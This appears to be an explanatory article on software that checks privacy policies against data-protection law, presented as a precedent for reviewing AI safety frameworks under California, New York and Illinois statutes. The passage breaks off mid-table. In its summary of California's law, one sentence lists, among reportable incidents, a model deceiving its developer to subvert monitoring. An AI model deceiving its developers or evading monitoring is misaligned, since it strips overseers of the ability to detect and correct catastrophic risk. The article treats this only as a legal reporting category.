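# Automated Privacy-Policy Compliance Analysis as a Precedent for Reviewing AI Safety Disclosures

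## Privacy policies, AI safety frameworks and how a machine checks a document

Automated privacy-policy compliance analysis uses software to check privacy policies against data-protection law. A privacy policy is the public document in which an organisation says what personal data it collects, why, and who it shares the data with. Computer scientists have worked on such software for more than a decade. In *SoK*, Pan, LaChance and colleagues (2026) reviewed 290 papers from 2010 to 2025 on privacy documents, of which 130 dealt with inconsistency or non-compliance.

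AI safety frameworks are a newer kind of document that poses a similar problem. A framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its frontier AI models, which are the largest and most capable ones. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require these frameworks, along with documentation for each new model and reports of serious incidents. Together, these three kinds of document are a developer's AI safety disclosures.

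The work on privacy policies may be a precedent because in both cases the law requires a company to describe its own conduct in its own words. The regulator cannot easily observe that conduct, so it has to start with the text. A data protection authority, the public body that enforces data-protection law in a country or region, has no ongoing access to a company's servers, and a state emergency office does not take part in a developer's risk assessments.

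### What privacy law obliges companies to write

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union (EU) since May 2018, sets out in three articles what companies must tell people about the use of their personal data, and how. Article 12 requires the information to be concise, intelligible and easy to find, in clear and plain language. Article 13 applies when a company collects data directly from a person. The company must give its identity and contact details, its purposes and legal basis, the recipients of the data, any transfers outside the EU, how long it keeps the data (or how it decides), the person's rights, and any significant automated decision-making. Article 14 applies when the company gets the data from another source, such as a data broker. It requires much the same information, plus the categories of data and their source, and normally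 gives the company at most a month to inform the person.

Each item on those lists is a requirement, meaning one thing that a law obliges a document to contain. Some requirements are conditional. For example, a company that never sends data abroad does not have to mention transfers, so a policy that omits them may be lawful. Someone who has only the document cannot always tell whether it is.

California's Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003 (CalOPPA) requires commercial websites and online services that collect personally identifiable information about Californians to post a privacy policy. The policy must list the categories of information collected and of third parties who may receive it, give an effective date, explain how users will learn of changes, and disclose how the service responds to browsers' "do not track" signals. Few app publishers make a separate version for California,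 so Zimmeck, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Analysis of Privacy Requirements for Mobile Apps*, treated CalOPPA and a similar Delaware statute as a national minimum. They also noted that a description of users' rights to see, edit and delete their data is optional under CalOPPA but compulsory under the federal law on children's privacy, so leaving it out is a gap in the policy for a children's game but not for a tax calculator.

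### What the AI laws oblige developers to write

California also acted first on AI safety frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large frontier developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics. These include the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights (the trained parameters), and risks from the developer's internal use of its own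 models. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Developers must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. Much of the report is simple fact, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk from internal use, by default every three months.

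Reports of critical safety incidents go to the same office. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The reports and the internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so only the state can run a checker over them.

A framework seems to need little content to comply with California's SB 53. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill's final amendments, says the law sets no particular standards for the disclosures and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk. A developer could arguably cover the topic of outside assessors by stating that it uses none. According to the same analysis, the amendments removed a requirement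 for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the ten topics almost word for word. But it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" it, a difference that matters to anyone writing a checklist. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

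Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, identifies three new features: a yearly audit by an independent third party, a requirement that the risk summaries in transparency reports be machine-readable, and a broader safe harbour for developers who choose to follow a designated federal standard instead. In California and New York, such a standard can replace only the incident-reporting rules, while in Illinois it must also match the state's requirements for risk assessment and independent audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the deadline for incident reports matches New York's and is far shorter than California's.

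| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
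| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

In all three states, the attorney general brings the case. The grounds include failing to publish a compliant document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false or misleading statement, and failing to follow one's own framework. The last ground makes a framework's wording legally important, because a developer that promises more can be held to more. In California and New York, the penalty clause applies only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents.

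### The reading problem, and an attempt to avoid it

Privacy regulators had far more policies to check than their staff could read. In 2014, 26 data protection authorities in the Global Privacy Enforcement Network took a week to examine the policies of 1,211 apps, or about 47 apps per authority. Zimmeck and colleagues cite that total as the reason for automating the job. At the same pace, the authorities would have needed about fifteen weeks to cover the 17,991 free Android apps in Zimmeck's own study, and many publishers would have revised their policies by then.

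Privacy policies are also long and hard to understand. *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (Adhikari, Das and Dewri, 2025), a survey of 109 papers, reports that policies average more than 2,500 words and that a person would need an estimated 181 hours or more a year to read every policy that applies to them. They follow no fixed structure, and even experts in law and policy disagree about what some of them mean.

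The precedent is somewhat weaker for AI safety disclosures, because the thresholds for computing power and revenue leave only a small number of companies, and a determined official could read every framework. More of the work comes from repetition and searching. Each substantially modified model needs a new report, and all three laws let a developer place the required information inside a larger document, such as a system card (a long technical description of a model).

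The Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P, was an attempt to get around the reading problem by replacing prose with a fixed code. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, recommended it in April 2002. A website would publish a coded file listing what data it collected, how it used the data, who received it and how long the site kept it. The user's browser compared the file with the user's preferences and could warn the user or block a cookie. Microsoft's Internet Explorer was the only major browser to give P3P lasting support, and it applied the standard only to cookies. Mozilla had removed its P3P code by 2007, Microsoft dropped support with Windows 10, and the consortium declared the standard obsolete in 2018. No law required sites to take part, and no mechanism ensured that a site's file matched what the site did. Free text remained the norm, and researchers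 turned to software that could read it.

An Illinois bill revives a small part of the idea. The engrossed *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* would require machine-readable summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims", whereas P3P was voluntary. But the bill does not define "machine-readable" or set common fields, so two developers' files may be no easier to compare than written prose. Pan and colleagues list machine-readable formats among the ideas worth revisiting now that language models exist.

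### The steps of an automated check

Systems differ a good deal in their machinery, but most of them follow roughly the same sequence.

1. Find the document. The software follows a link from a website or app store and downloads the page. A broken link can look exactly like a missing policy.
2. Split it into passages, usually paragraphs or sentences. Short pieces are easier to label but lose context: "We never share it" means little without the sentence before.
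3. Label each passage with the practice it describes, such as collection by the company, sharing with third parties, retention or security. The labels may come from hand-written rules, from a language model with instructions, or from a classifier, a program that learns from examples. Zimmeck and colleagues trained classifiers on an annotated corpus, a collection of documents in which people have marked which passages state which practices. Theirs held 115 policies.
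4. Apply the legal rule, rewritten as a condition on the labels. If the law requires a retention period and no passage carries the label "retention", the requirement is unmet.
5. Flag the gap for a person to examine.
6. In some systems, compare the document with behaviour. Zimmeck and colleagues used static analysis, which means examining a program's code without running it, to infer what data the program can access or send.

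The fourth step requires a legal judgment about what a program should conclude when a policy does not mention location data. Zimmeck and colleagues took silence to mean that the app does not collect such data, a reading they drew from past actions by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator. Under that rule, the program flags an app that sends location data if its policy does not mention them. If silence counted as no statement either way, sending the data would not contradict the policy.

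They also warned that a flag is only a potential compliance issue until a lawyer confirms the violation. The requirement may not apply to that app, reasonable lawyers may interpret the law differently, and the software makes mistakes.

Mistakes also accumulate along the chain. If four steps are each right 90% of the time, independently of one another, all four are right only about 66% of the time. A good score for labelling passages is therefore fairly weak evidence that the final flag is reliable.

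### How researchers score a check

In an invented example of how the usual measures work, two lawyers and a tool each check the same ten policies and note which ones don't say how long the company keeps data.

| | Policies marked as lacking a retention period |
|---|---|
| Lawyer A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Lawyer B | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Tool | 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 |

This example treats Lawyer A's answers as correct. Precision is the share of the tool's flags that are correct, here three of five, or 0.60. Recall is the share of real gaps that the tool flags, here three of four, or 0.75. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × (0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure, so a tool cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Accuracy, the share of all ten policies judged correctly, is a poor guide when gaps are rare. A tool that never flagged anything would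 judge six of the ten correctly but find no gaps.

The relative importance of precision and recall depends on the user. Low precision wastes a regulator's time on false alarms, while low recall lets real gaps go unnoticed because nobody checks documents that weren't flagged.

If Lawyer B's answers are taken as correct instead, the same tool flags give a precision of only 0.40, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.44. Because scores can depend on whose labels are used, researchers report annotator agreement, meaning how often people labelling the same text independently choose the same label. The two lawyers agree on eight of the ten policies, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Observed disagreement is 0.20. The lawyers gave twenty labels, eight "missing"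 and twelve "present", and two labels drawn at random from that pool would differ about 0.51 of the time. Alpha is therefore about 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

### Present, clear and true

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what the tool checked. It may test whether a required statement is present, clear or true, and success at one of these is very weak evidence of success at the others. A completeness check tests only whether a document contains every statement required of it. In the GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 list the required information, and Article 12 covers clarity.

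Snapchat's old privacy policy shows that a disclosure can be present and clear but still inaccurate. The company wrote that it did not "ask for, track, or access any location-specific information", but Zimmeck and colleagues recount that its Android app was sending location data, derived from Wi-Fi and mobile networks, to analytics companies. The discrepancy surfaced only when a researcher examined how the app deleted data. A privacy group took his report to the FTC, which investigated and required Snapchat to set up a comprehensive privacy programme.

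The AI laws contain the same division. The requirement to cover the ten topics concerns presence, New York's "in detail" requirement is closer to clarity, and the ban on materially false or misleading statements concerns truth. Proving a statement false is not enough to establish a violation of that ban, because all three laws exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

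## Turning legal duties into checklists and labelled examples

A completeness check needs a yes-or-no question for each requirement, but laws aren't written that way. Somebody has to read the duty, decide what wording would satisfy it, and write that down precisely enough for a program or a law student to apply it to thousands of passages. Most systems also need labelled examples, to train a classifier or to measure how often the tool is right. Writing the questions and labelling the examples both involve legal judgment, and a mistake in either will affect the results.

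### A test for one requirement

The GDPR requires a company to state how long it will store personal data or, if that is not possible, the criteria it uses to decide. This is about as concrete as transparency duties get. A test for it might have three steps:

1. Does any passage talk about how long the company keeps personal data? If none does, the requirement is unmet.
2. Does the passage give a period that a reader could mark on a calendar, with a length and a starting point? If so, the requirement is met.
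3. If it gives no period, does it give a criterion from which an outsider could work out when the data will go? If so, the requirement is met. If not, a lawyer should look at it.

The table applies the test to two invented sentences and to a policy that is silent.

| What the policy says about retention | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We delete your account data six months after you close your account." | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Met |
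| "We keep your data for as long as necessary to provide our services." | Yes | No | Doubtful | Send to a lawyer |
| Nothing | No | Not reached | Not reached | Unmet |

The vague sentence causes trouble because a tool that stopped after the first step would pass it. "As long as necessary" looks like a criterion, but the GDPR already forbids companies to keep personal data longer than necessary, so a company that writes this only promises to obey the law. Legiscope, a compliance vendor, warns companies that the phrase has drawn specific criticism. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, called it insufficient in its 2018 guidelines on transparency.

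Even the precise sentence covers account data but leaves out payment records and location history. A program that checks the requirement once per document will still record it as met. The program also can't apply the words "if that is not possible". A company may give criteria when it could easily have named a period, and only someone who knows the company's systems could tell.

A privacy policy's silence about retention is easy to interpret, because every company that holds personal data has to say something about it. Silence is harder to interpret for conditional requirements, such as those on transfers abroad, and for location data, where Zimmeck and colleagues read it as a denial. Whoever writes the checklist therefore has to decide for each requirement whether silence counts as a breach, a denial or no evidence.

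The 2017 system first searched a policy for keywords such as "geo" and "gps", and returned the negative answer if it found none. Policies that denied sharing location data, never mentioned the subject, or discussed it in words outside the keyword list could therefore all get the same label.

### Three checklists

In 2016, Wilson, Schaub and colleagues, in *The creation and analysis of a Website privacy policy corpus*, released OPP-115, an annotated corpus of 115 website privacy policies that became the standard one in the field. Its labelling scheme has ten categories:

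- collection and use by the company itself
- sharing with, or collection by, third parties
- users' choices and controls
- users' access to their data, and their ability to edit or delete it
- retention
- security
- changes to the policy
- "do not track" signals
- practices for particular groups, such as children or Californians
- everything else

According to *Privacy at Scale* (Srinath, Wilson and Giles, 2020), the team built the scheme from the bottom up with advice from legal experts. It describes what policies tend to contain and was not designed as a list of what any one law requires.

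In *Word-level Annotation of GDPR Transparency Compliance in Privacy Policies*, Cory, Rieder and colleagues (2026) drew 21 requirements from Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR. Three concern who the company is and how to reach it and its data protection officer, ten concern what it does with the data, and eight are rights that the policy must explain. An earlier version of the paper, by Cory, Raschke and colleagues (2025), lists the requirements with their legal references.

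*Evaluating Privacy Policies under Modern Privacy Laws At Scale*, by Xie, Ramakrishnan and Li, has the widest of the three schemes. Three specialists read the GDPR and nine American state laws, as they stood in January 2025, and found 34 distinct clauses that at least one of the laws requires in a privacy policy. Only six of the clauses appear in all ten laws. Eighteen appear in a single law, eleven of them in California's and seven in the GDPR.

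| | OPP-115 | Cory and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Existing policies, with legal advice | Two articles of the GDPR | The GDPR and nine US state laws |
| Size | 10 categories | 21 requirements | 34 clauses |
| Retention | Own category | Own label | Own clause, for the GDPR only |
| Legal basis for using the data | No category of its own | Own label | No clause |
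| Right to complain to a regulator | No category of its own | Own label | Own clause, for the GDPR only |

A retention label can still mean different things. Under OPP-115's ten categories, a sentence that gives a precise period and one that says "as long as necessary" both count as retention. Cory and colleagues gave their language models "for 6 months" as the example and told them to leave out a phrase when unsure. This suggests that the models should reject "as long as necessary", but doesn't settle the question. Xie and colleagues tested whether a passage covers the required content. They left retention out of a second, more detailed round because the criteria that companies give vary widely.

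The two newer teams also disagree about what the GDPR requires. Xie's table marks 17 clauses as GDPR requirements, while Cory's list has 21. The extra four are the company's name as a separate item, the contact details of the data protection officer, the legal basis for using the data, and the "legitimate interests" on which a company may rely instead of consent. Xie and colleagues left out legitimate interests because they consider it the most ambiguous clause in the GDPR, open to very broad readings. This is understandable in a study that needs reliable labels, but it leaves out one of the items on which a regulator might most want help. A policy could also satisfy all 17 clauses without naming any legal basis.

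Another difference is whether a policy must list the categories of data that a company collects. The GDPR explicitly requires this only in Article 14, which covers data obtained from sources other than the person concerned. Xie and colleagues therefore require the list only for such data. Cory and colleagues argue that the distinction hardly matters, because a company cannot properly explain its purposes under Article 13 without describing the data. If a shop collects data only from its own customers and never lists the categories, its policy is complete on Xie's reading but has a gap on Cory's.

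Part of a legal duty gets lost in labelling even where everyone agrees that the duty applies. Cory and colleagues write that listing users' rights is not enough, and that a company must explain what the rights mean and how to exercise them. But the example in their instructions for the right of access is only "you have the right to access your data". A policy that listed all eight rights in one sentence could therefore receive all eight labels. The labels omit the requirement to explain, probably because no short phrase in a policy corresponds to it.

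Xie and colleagues also merged "sharing", "selling" and "disclosing" data into one category, because state laws differ on whether these are separate acts. They don't count retention as a Californian requirement for privacy policies, because California requires that information in a separate notice at the point of collection, which may not be part of the policy. A tool that read only privacy policies would often report this information as missing when the company had provided it elsewhere. The same error could occur under the AI laws, which let a developer put required information inside a larger document.

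### Where the labelled examples came from

OPP-115 contains about 267,000 words and 23,000 labelled practices, or roughly 200 labels per policy. Law students at Fordham University and the University of Pittsburgh labelled the policies paragraph by paragraph, marking the words that described each practice. Three students read each policy, so each of the ten students read between 34 and 35 policies on average.

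Three readers will often give slightly different answers, so anyone who uses the corpus needs a rule for combining them. Zimmeck and colleagues kept a label if two of the three students had chosen it. They also ignored how often a policy mentioned a practice, reasoning that only whether the policy disclosed it at all was legally relevant. The students had made 2,831 labels for the eight practices in the study.

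*MAPS* (Zimmeck, Story and colleagues, 2019) introduced a second corpus, APP-350, of privacy policies for phone apps. It covers all 247 Android apps that had more than 50 million installs, plus 103 chosen at random from apps with more than 5 million. One author, a lawyer with experience in privacy law, labelled all 350 policies. To check the lawyer's work, the team paid two law students from outside the project $14 an hour to label the same 35 policies independently.

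APP-350 handles policies that don't mention a practice better than the 2017 system did. Its labels distinguish statements that the app does something from denials that it does, and because the lawyer labelled every policy in full, any unlabelled text counts as saying nothing either way. Denials were too rare for a classifier to learn from, so the team edited sentences in 142 policies by hand, changing "we collect" to "we do not collect", for example. They used the common forms of negation in the same proportions as in real denials. This gave the classifier more examples, but the edited denials are probably tidier than those drafted by a company's lawyer.

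Cory and colleagues had a language model draft the labels. Two people then corrected each passage separately, and a panel of experts settled any differences. Six specialists produced 25,260 labels for 200 app policies. Each reviewer needed about 15 minutes per policy, so the two reviews alone took around 100 hours, far less time than labelling from scratch. However, reviewers who start with a model's draft may notice wrong labels more readily than missing ones. The team then used the corrected labels to score language models, so any labels still missing would have affected the scores.

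### How often trained readers agree

The students' agreement on OPP-115 was fairly poor. These are the figures from Zimmeck and colleagues for the eight practices:

| Practice | Policies on which all three students agreed, of 115 | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing device identifiers | 101 | 0.76 |
| Collecting device identifiers | 92 | 0.72 |
| Collecting location | 85 | 0.64 |
| Notice of policy changes | 86 | 0.64 |
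| Rights to access, edit and delete | 80 | 0.59 |
| Sharing contact information | 85 | 0.58 |
| Collecting contact information | 86 | 0.50 |
| Sharing location | 95 | 0.48 |

By convention, an alpha above 0.8 is good, one from 0.67 to 0.8 is fair, and one below 0.67 is doubtful. Of the eight practices, two have fair alphas and six have doubtful ones.

Location sharing has the lowest alpha but nearly the highest raw agreement because few policies mentioned it. The published numbers imply that only about one judgment in eight recorded the practice. Three students who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time whether or not they have read carefully, and alpha discounts that kind of agreement. The students agreed easily on policies that plainly didn't mention location sharing but much less on the few that might have, which are the ones a regulator would mostly care about.

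On APP-350 the mean alpha was 0.78, just short of good. The lowest figure among the practices the team kept was 0.49, for third parties' access to a SIM card's serial number. The mean does not show that APP-350 has much better labels, because it covers only the 35 policies that three people read, and one lawyer labelled the other 315. The team also dropped some practices, such as collecting a user's age or postal address, partly because of unreliable labels. Narrow questions probably raised agreement too, as "does the policy mention GPS?" leaves less room for interpretation than "does it describe users' rights?"

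Training alone doesn't remove the disagreement. Joel Reidenberg, a law professor at Fordham who worked on both corpora, had already tested this with colleagues in *Disagreeable Privacy Policies* (2015). They gave the same policies and nine questions about them to privacy experts, graduate students in law and public policy, and crowd workers (ordinary internet users paid small sums for online tasks). The groups mostly agreed on what some statements about collection and deletion meant, but diverged a good deal on sharing with third parties. The two less expert groups differed from the experts, who also differed among themselves.

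These results suggest that cheap labels from crowd workers may be unreliable, at least for the harder questions. They also suggest that part of the problem lies in the documents, since even careful readers cannot recover a meaning that the drafter left out. Adhikari and colleagues note that drafters often choose vague wording to give the organisation flexibility, which can hide harmful practices.

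People seem to agree more about the law than about the policies. The three specialists on Xie's team had a kappa (a measure much like alpha) of 0.88 on which clauses the ten laws contained, before they discussed their differences. The comparison is loose because the specialists were close colleagues and several of the state laws copy one another's language. Still, it suggests that writing the checklist is easier than deciding whether a given sentence satisfies an item on it.

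### Is random disagreement harmless?

Zimmeck's two teams both knew that their agreement figures were low, and both argued that a classifier can learn from inconsistent labels as long as the inconsistency looks like random noise. If three students each make occasional mistakes in different places, the classifier can still learn the pattern their labels share. It is much worse if one student has misunderstood the task, because the classifier will learn a mistake that is made consistently.

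In 2017, Zimmeck and colleagues tested whether students' labelling errors were random. When three students disagree on a yes-or-no question, one is outvoted. If the errors are random, each student should be outvoted in about a third of the disputes he or she takes part in. The binomial test gives the probability that a student would be outvoted at least as often as he or she actually was, if the true rate were one third. The team ran it for ten students and eight practices, separately for labels a student had missed and labels a student had added, for a total of 160 tests. Eleven were statistically significant at the 5% level.

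That result looks reassuring. With 160 tests at that level, chance alone would produce up to eight cases. Nearly half of the eleven cases came from one student, listed as Gil. When the team removed the affected labels from the training data, accuracy rose slightly for some practices and fell slightly for others.

However, the test was weak. The probability of a student losing both of two disputes by chance is 1/3 × 1/3, or 0.11, which is not significant. It takes three losses out of three to get below 0.05. For missed labels on location sharing, the average student took part in only 1.8 disputes, so for many students no result could have counted as evidence of a problem.

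The test also has a more basic flaw, which more data would not fix. It can detect an unusual student but not an ambiguous sentence. If clauses are so unclear that law students label them at random, each student on a panel of three will be outvoted in about a third of the disputes. The test will find nothing wrong, even though the majority labels are arbitrary. If 60% of lawyers would read a clause as a disclosure, equally competent panels of three would label it "disclosed" about 65% of the time and give it the opposite label about 35% of the time.

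In 2019, Zimmeck and colleagues themselves attributed the generally low agreement in this field to vague and ambiguous policy language. That explanation fits poorly with the claim that the disagreement is noise, because vagueness comes from particular wordings, and the same wordings recur across policies.

For location sharing, the published figures contain enough detail to work out roughly how the students voted:

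| Students who found a location-sharing statement | Policies | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 6 | Disclosed |
| Two | 6 | Disclosed |
| One | 14 | Not disclosed |
| None | 89 | Not disclosed |

At least one law student found a disclosure in 26 policies, but the majority rule kept that label for only 12. The corpus recorded the other 14 the same way as the 89 in which no student found one. Under the rule that silence means the practice does not occur, a tool that has learned these labels well will flag an app that shares location data and has a policy like one of those 14. Yet one trained reader in three thought that the policy disclosed the sharing, and the company's lawyer would certainly argue the same.

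Companies are supposed to disclose clearly, and a disclosure that two out of three law students fail to find is arguably unclear, so flagging the policy may still be right. The majority label would then be a crude test of clarity rather than presence, and the person who receives the flag should know that. Some of the 14 may also be mistakes by the student who added the label rather than cases of real ambiguity, and the votes alone don't show which.

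The defence also applies only to training, where many examples can average out the noise. Researchers use the same kind of label to test the tool, on 40 policies in the 2017 study, and there the noise does not average out in the tool's favour. If the majority label is wrong for one policy in ten, a perfect tool would score 90%, and a tool that had learned to copy the students' habits could score higher. The accuracy figures in this field therefore partly measure how closely a tool's answers match those of a small panel of law students.

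It would help to record how the annotators voted on each passage, such as "two out of three", because a tool trained on those labels could send disputed passages to a lawyer instead of labelling them itself. Storing the votes takes no extra effort. OPP-115 includes them, but APP-350 mostly doesn't because one person labelled nine tenths of it.

### Corpora and changes in the law

The OPP-115 corpus came out two years before the GDPR took effect, and many later systems were trained on it. Srinath and colleagues list several, including one that answers users' questions about a policy and another that summarises policies. The corpus has aged in three ways.

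OPP-115 has no category for some legal requirements, including the legal basis of processing, the right to take data to another service, and the right to complain to a regulator. A classifier trained on its ten categories cannot detect when a policy omits one of these, however accurate it is on the rest.

Policies have also changed. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (Wagner, 2022) collected more than 50,000 distinct policy texts from 1996 to 2021. Their average length roughly doubled in the last ten years of that period, with significant increases after both the GDPR and California's 2020 privacy law. Terms such as "data portability" and "erasure" became 15% to 25% more common around and after the GDPR. A classifier trained on older policies has few examples of this language in its training data.

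Finally, some old labels no longer mean the same thing. In OPP-115, "identifier" covered whatever the other labels didn't. California's law defines the term broadly and specifically, so Xie and colleagues had to redefine the label. They also added four new labels, including one for biometric data.

The same team counted how many of the 34 clauses had usable examples in existing corpora. OPP-115 supplied them for only six. Two newer corpora brought the total to 18. PPGDPR contains 304 app policies labelled under Article 13 of the GDPR, and C3PA contains the policies of 411 organisations labelled under Californian law. The labels in these newer corpora did not always match the clauses. PPGDPR, for example, has one label for both the right to correct data and the right to delete it, so it could not be used to check either right separately.

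For the other 16 clauses, Xie and colleagues labelled randomly drawn passages themselves until they had 50 that satisfied each clause and 50 that didn't. They fell short on two clauses, finding only seven passages that announced the sale of sensitive data and one that announced the sale of biometric data. A perfect score on the biometric clause would mean only that the model recognised one passage. Rare disclosures are often the ones a regulator most wants to find, but there may be too few of them to test a tool properly. Anyone building a corpus of AI safety frameworks would face this problem from the start, because so few developers write them.

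A more recent answer is to have language models do the labelling. OPPT, a scheme released in January 2026, extends OPP-115's ten categories to 14 to cover the GDPR, Californian law and the EU's AI Act. Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, labelled 3,651 passages from 123 technology companies' policies, and their consensus determined the final labels. This makes it cheap to relabel everything when a law changes, which nobody could afford to do with law students. But it also brings back the majority vote, without any lawyers voting. The models learned from much of the same text and may well share the same misreadings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three lawyers.

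## Trained classifiers and rule-based checkers

The policy checkers that predate instruction-following language models, most of them built between 2014 and 2023, are now obsolete. They are still worth understanding because they worked in small, separate steps, which makes it fairly easy to see where they went wrong.

### One passage through a word-counting classifier

Zimmeck and colleagues ran a system called MAPS on about a million Android apps in 2018. *Natural Language Processing for Mobile App Privacy Compliance*, by Story, Zimmeck and colleagues, describes the part of MAPS that reads policies. Suppose a shopping app's policy contains this passage: "We collect your location to suggest nearby shops. Our advertising partners may receive your email address."

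1. The program puts the text in lower case and tidies the punctuation. For some classifiers it also drops sentences that lack a relevant keyword, so the location classifier might receive only the first sentence.
2. It lists the words and the pairs of neighbouring words, leaving out very common words such as "we" and "to". Each remaining term gets a weight, which is higher if few passages contain it. In the usual formula the weight is ln((1 + n) / (1 + d)) + 1, where n is the number of passages and d is the number that contain the term. If 600 of 1,000 passages contain "information" and 20 contain "gps", their weights are about 1.5 and 4.9.
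3. It adds yes-or-no entries for phrases that the researchers had found useful, such as "not collect".
4. Separate classifiers decide which types of data the passage mentions, whether it concerns the company or a third party, and whether it affirms or denies the practice. Most of them multiply each number by a learned weight, add up the results and answer "yes" if the total passes a threshold.
5. The program combines the answers. A policy discloses a practice if at least one passage gets a "yes" for the data type, the party and the affirmation.

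The three-way split reduces the number of labelled examples needed. Training a separate classifier for every combination would have required 68 classifiers, most with fewer than 100 positive examples. For instance, only seven training passages contained a denial that third parties could access location from cell towers. With the split, MAPS needed 22 classifiers, and any passage about third parties could help train the third-party classifier, whatever data the passage mentioned.

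For the invented passage, the classifiers should return positive results for location, email address, company, third party and affirmed, but the program doesn't record which party goes with which data. It therefore records four disclosures, although the policy makes only two. One of the false ones is that advertisers receive the user's location. If the app does send them location data, MAPS will treat the practice as disclosed and won't flag it.

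Story and colleagues noticed this problem and suggested classifying sentences instead of paragraphs. That would fix the example but not another error they found, where a single sentence said that the company did not do something but third parties did. PolicyLint and PoliGraph, tools covered in a later section, use grammar to link each party to its data.

MAPS removes common English words using a standard list that includes "not", so "We collect your location" and "We do not collect your location" both become "collect location". Adding word pairs didn't help, because MAPS had already removed the "not", and the F1 score for spotting denials fell by two points. The hand-picked phrases raised the score from 73% to 86%.

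### Polisis and words with similar meanings

A classifier that counts words treats "erase" and "delete" as unrelated. If the training policies only use "delete", it may miss a policy that says "erase". *Polisis* (Harkous, Fawaz and colleagues, 2018) addresses this with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (300 in this case) learned from the words that tend to appear near it. Words used in similar ways get similar lists. This step needs no labelled data, so the team could use 130,326 app policies. They also learned numbers for fragments of three to six letters, which help the program represent misspelt or unfamiliar words.

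Polisis then applies two layers of neural networks. The top layer assigns each passage to one or more categories from the OPP-115 corpus, such as retention or third-party sharing. The lower layer has 20 classifiers that fill in details, such as the type of data, the purpose or the retention period. The program uses only the details relevant to the assigned categories, so it ignores a retention period if the passage is about changes to the policy. It can assign 122 possible details, far more than earlier tools offered. The team trained the networks on 65 of the OPP-115 policies and tested them on the other 50.

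Across the categories, average precision was 0.85, average recall 0.79 and average F1 0.81. For retention, the figures were 0.83, 0.66 and 0.71. These reported scores look good, but a footnote explains that each is the average of two others, one for predicting that a label is present and one for predicting that it is absent.

Averaging recall for presence and absence can hide poor detection of rare labels. Few passages concern retention, and the classifier can label nearly all the others correctly by defaulting to "no", so its recall for absence must be close to 1. If the average is 0.66, recall for presence is only about 0.33, which suggests that Polisis found about a third of the passages that the law students had labelled as retention. The 50 test policies contained 88 such passages, fewer than two per policy on average, so a missed passage could easily mean a missed disclosure.

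Harkous and colleagues also used Polisis to give each policy coloured icons that summarise matters such as unexpected uses of data. The icons matched those based on the law students' labels 88.4% of the time on average, but only 80% for retention. Some of this agreement was easy to achieve, because the students' labels gave 41 of the 50 policies a red icon for unexpected use. A program that always assigned red would have scored 82% on that icon, against 92% for Polisis. For this test the team accepted a label if any one student had chosen it, a looser rule than the majority vote in Zimmeck's 2017 study.

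### Duties that always apply and duties that depend on context

CompAI, described in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Automation for Compliance Checking Against GDPR* (Amaral Cejas, 2023), checks whether a privacy policy is complete by working through the GDPR's list of requirements, which neither MAPS nor Polisis does. A group at the University of Luxembourg built it, working with the law firm Linklaters. The researchers spent about 30 hours in meetings with legal experts agreeing on 56 kinds of information that a policy might contain. They then wrote 23 criteria, most of them in the form "if X is true, the policy must contain Y".

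| What triggers the duty | Example of a condition | What the policy must then contain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it always applies | None | How long the company keeps data |
| The company's situation | The company is outside the EU | The name and contact details of its representative in the EU |
| The policy's own text | The policy relies on consent | The right to withdraw consent |

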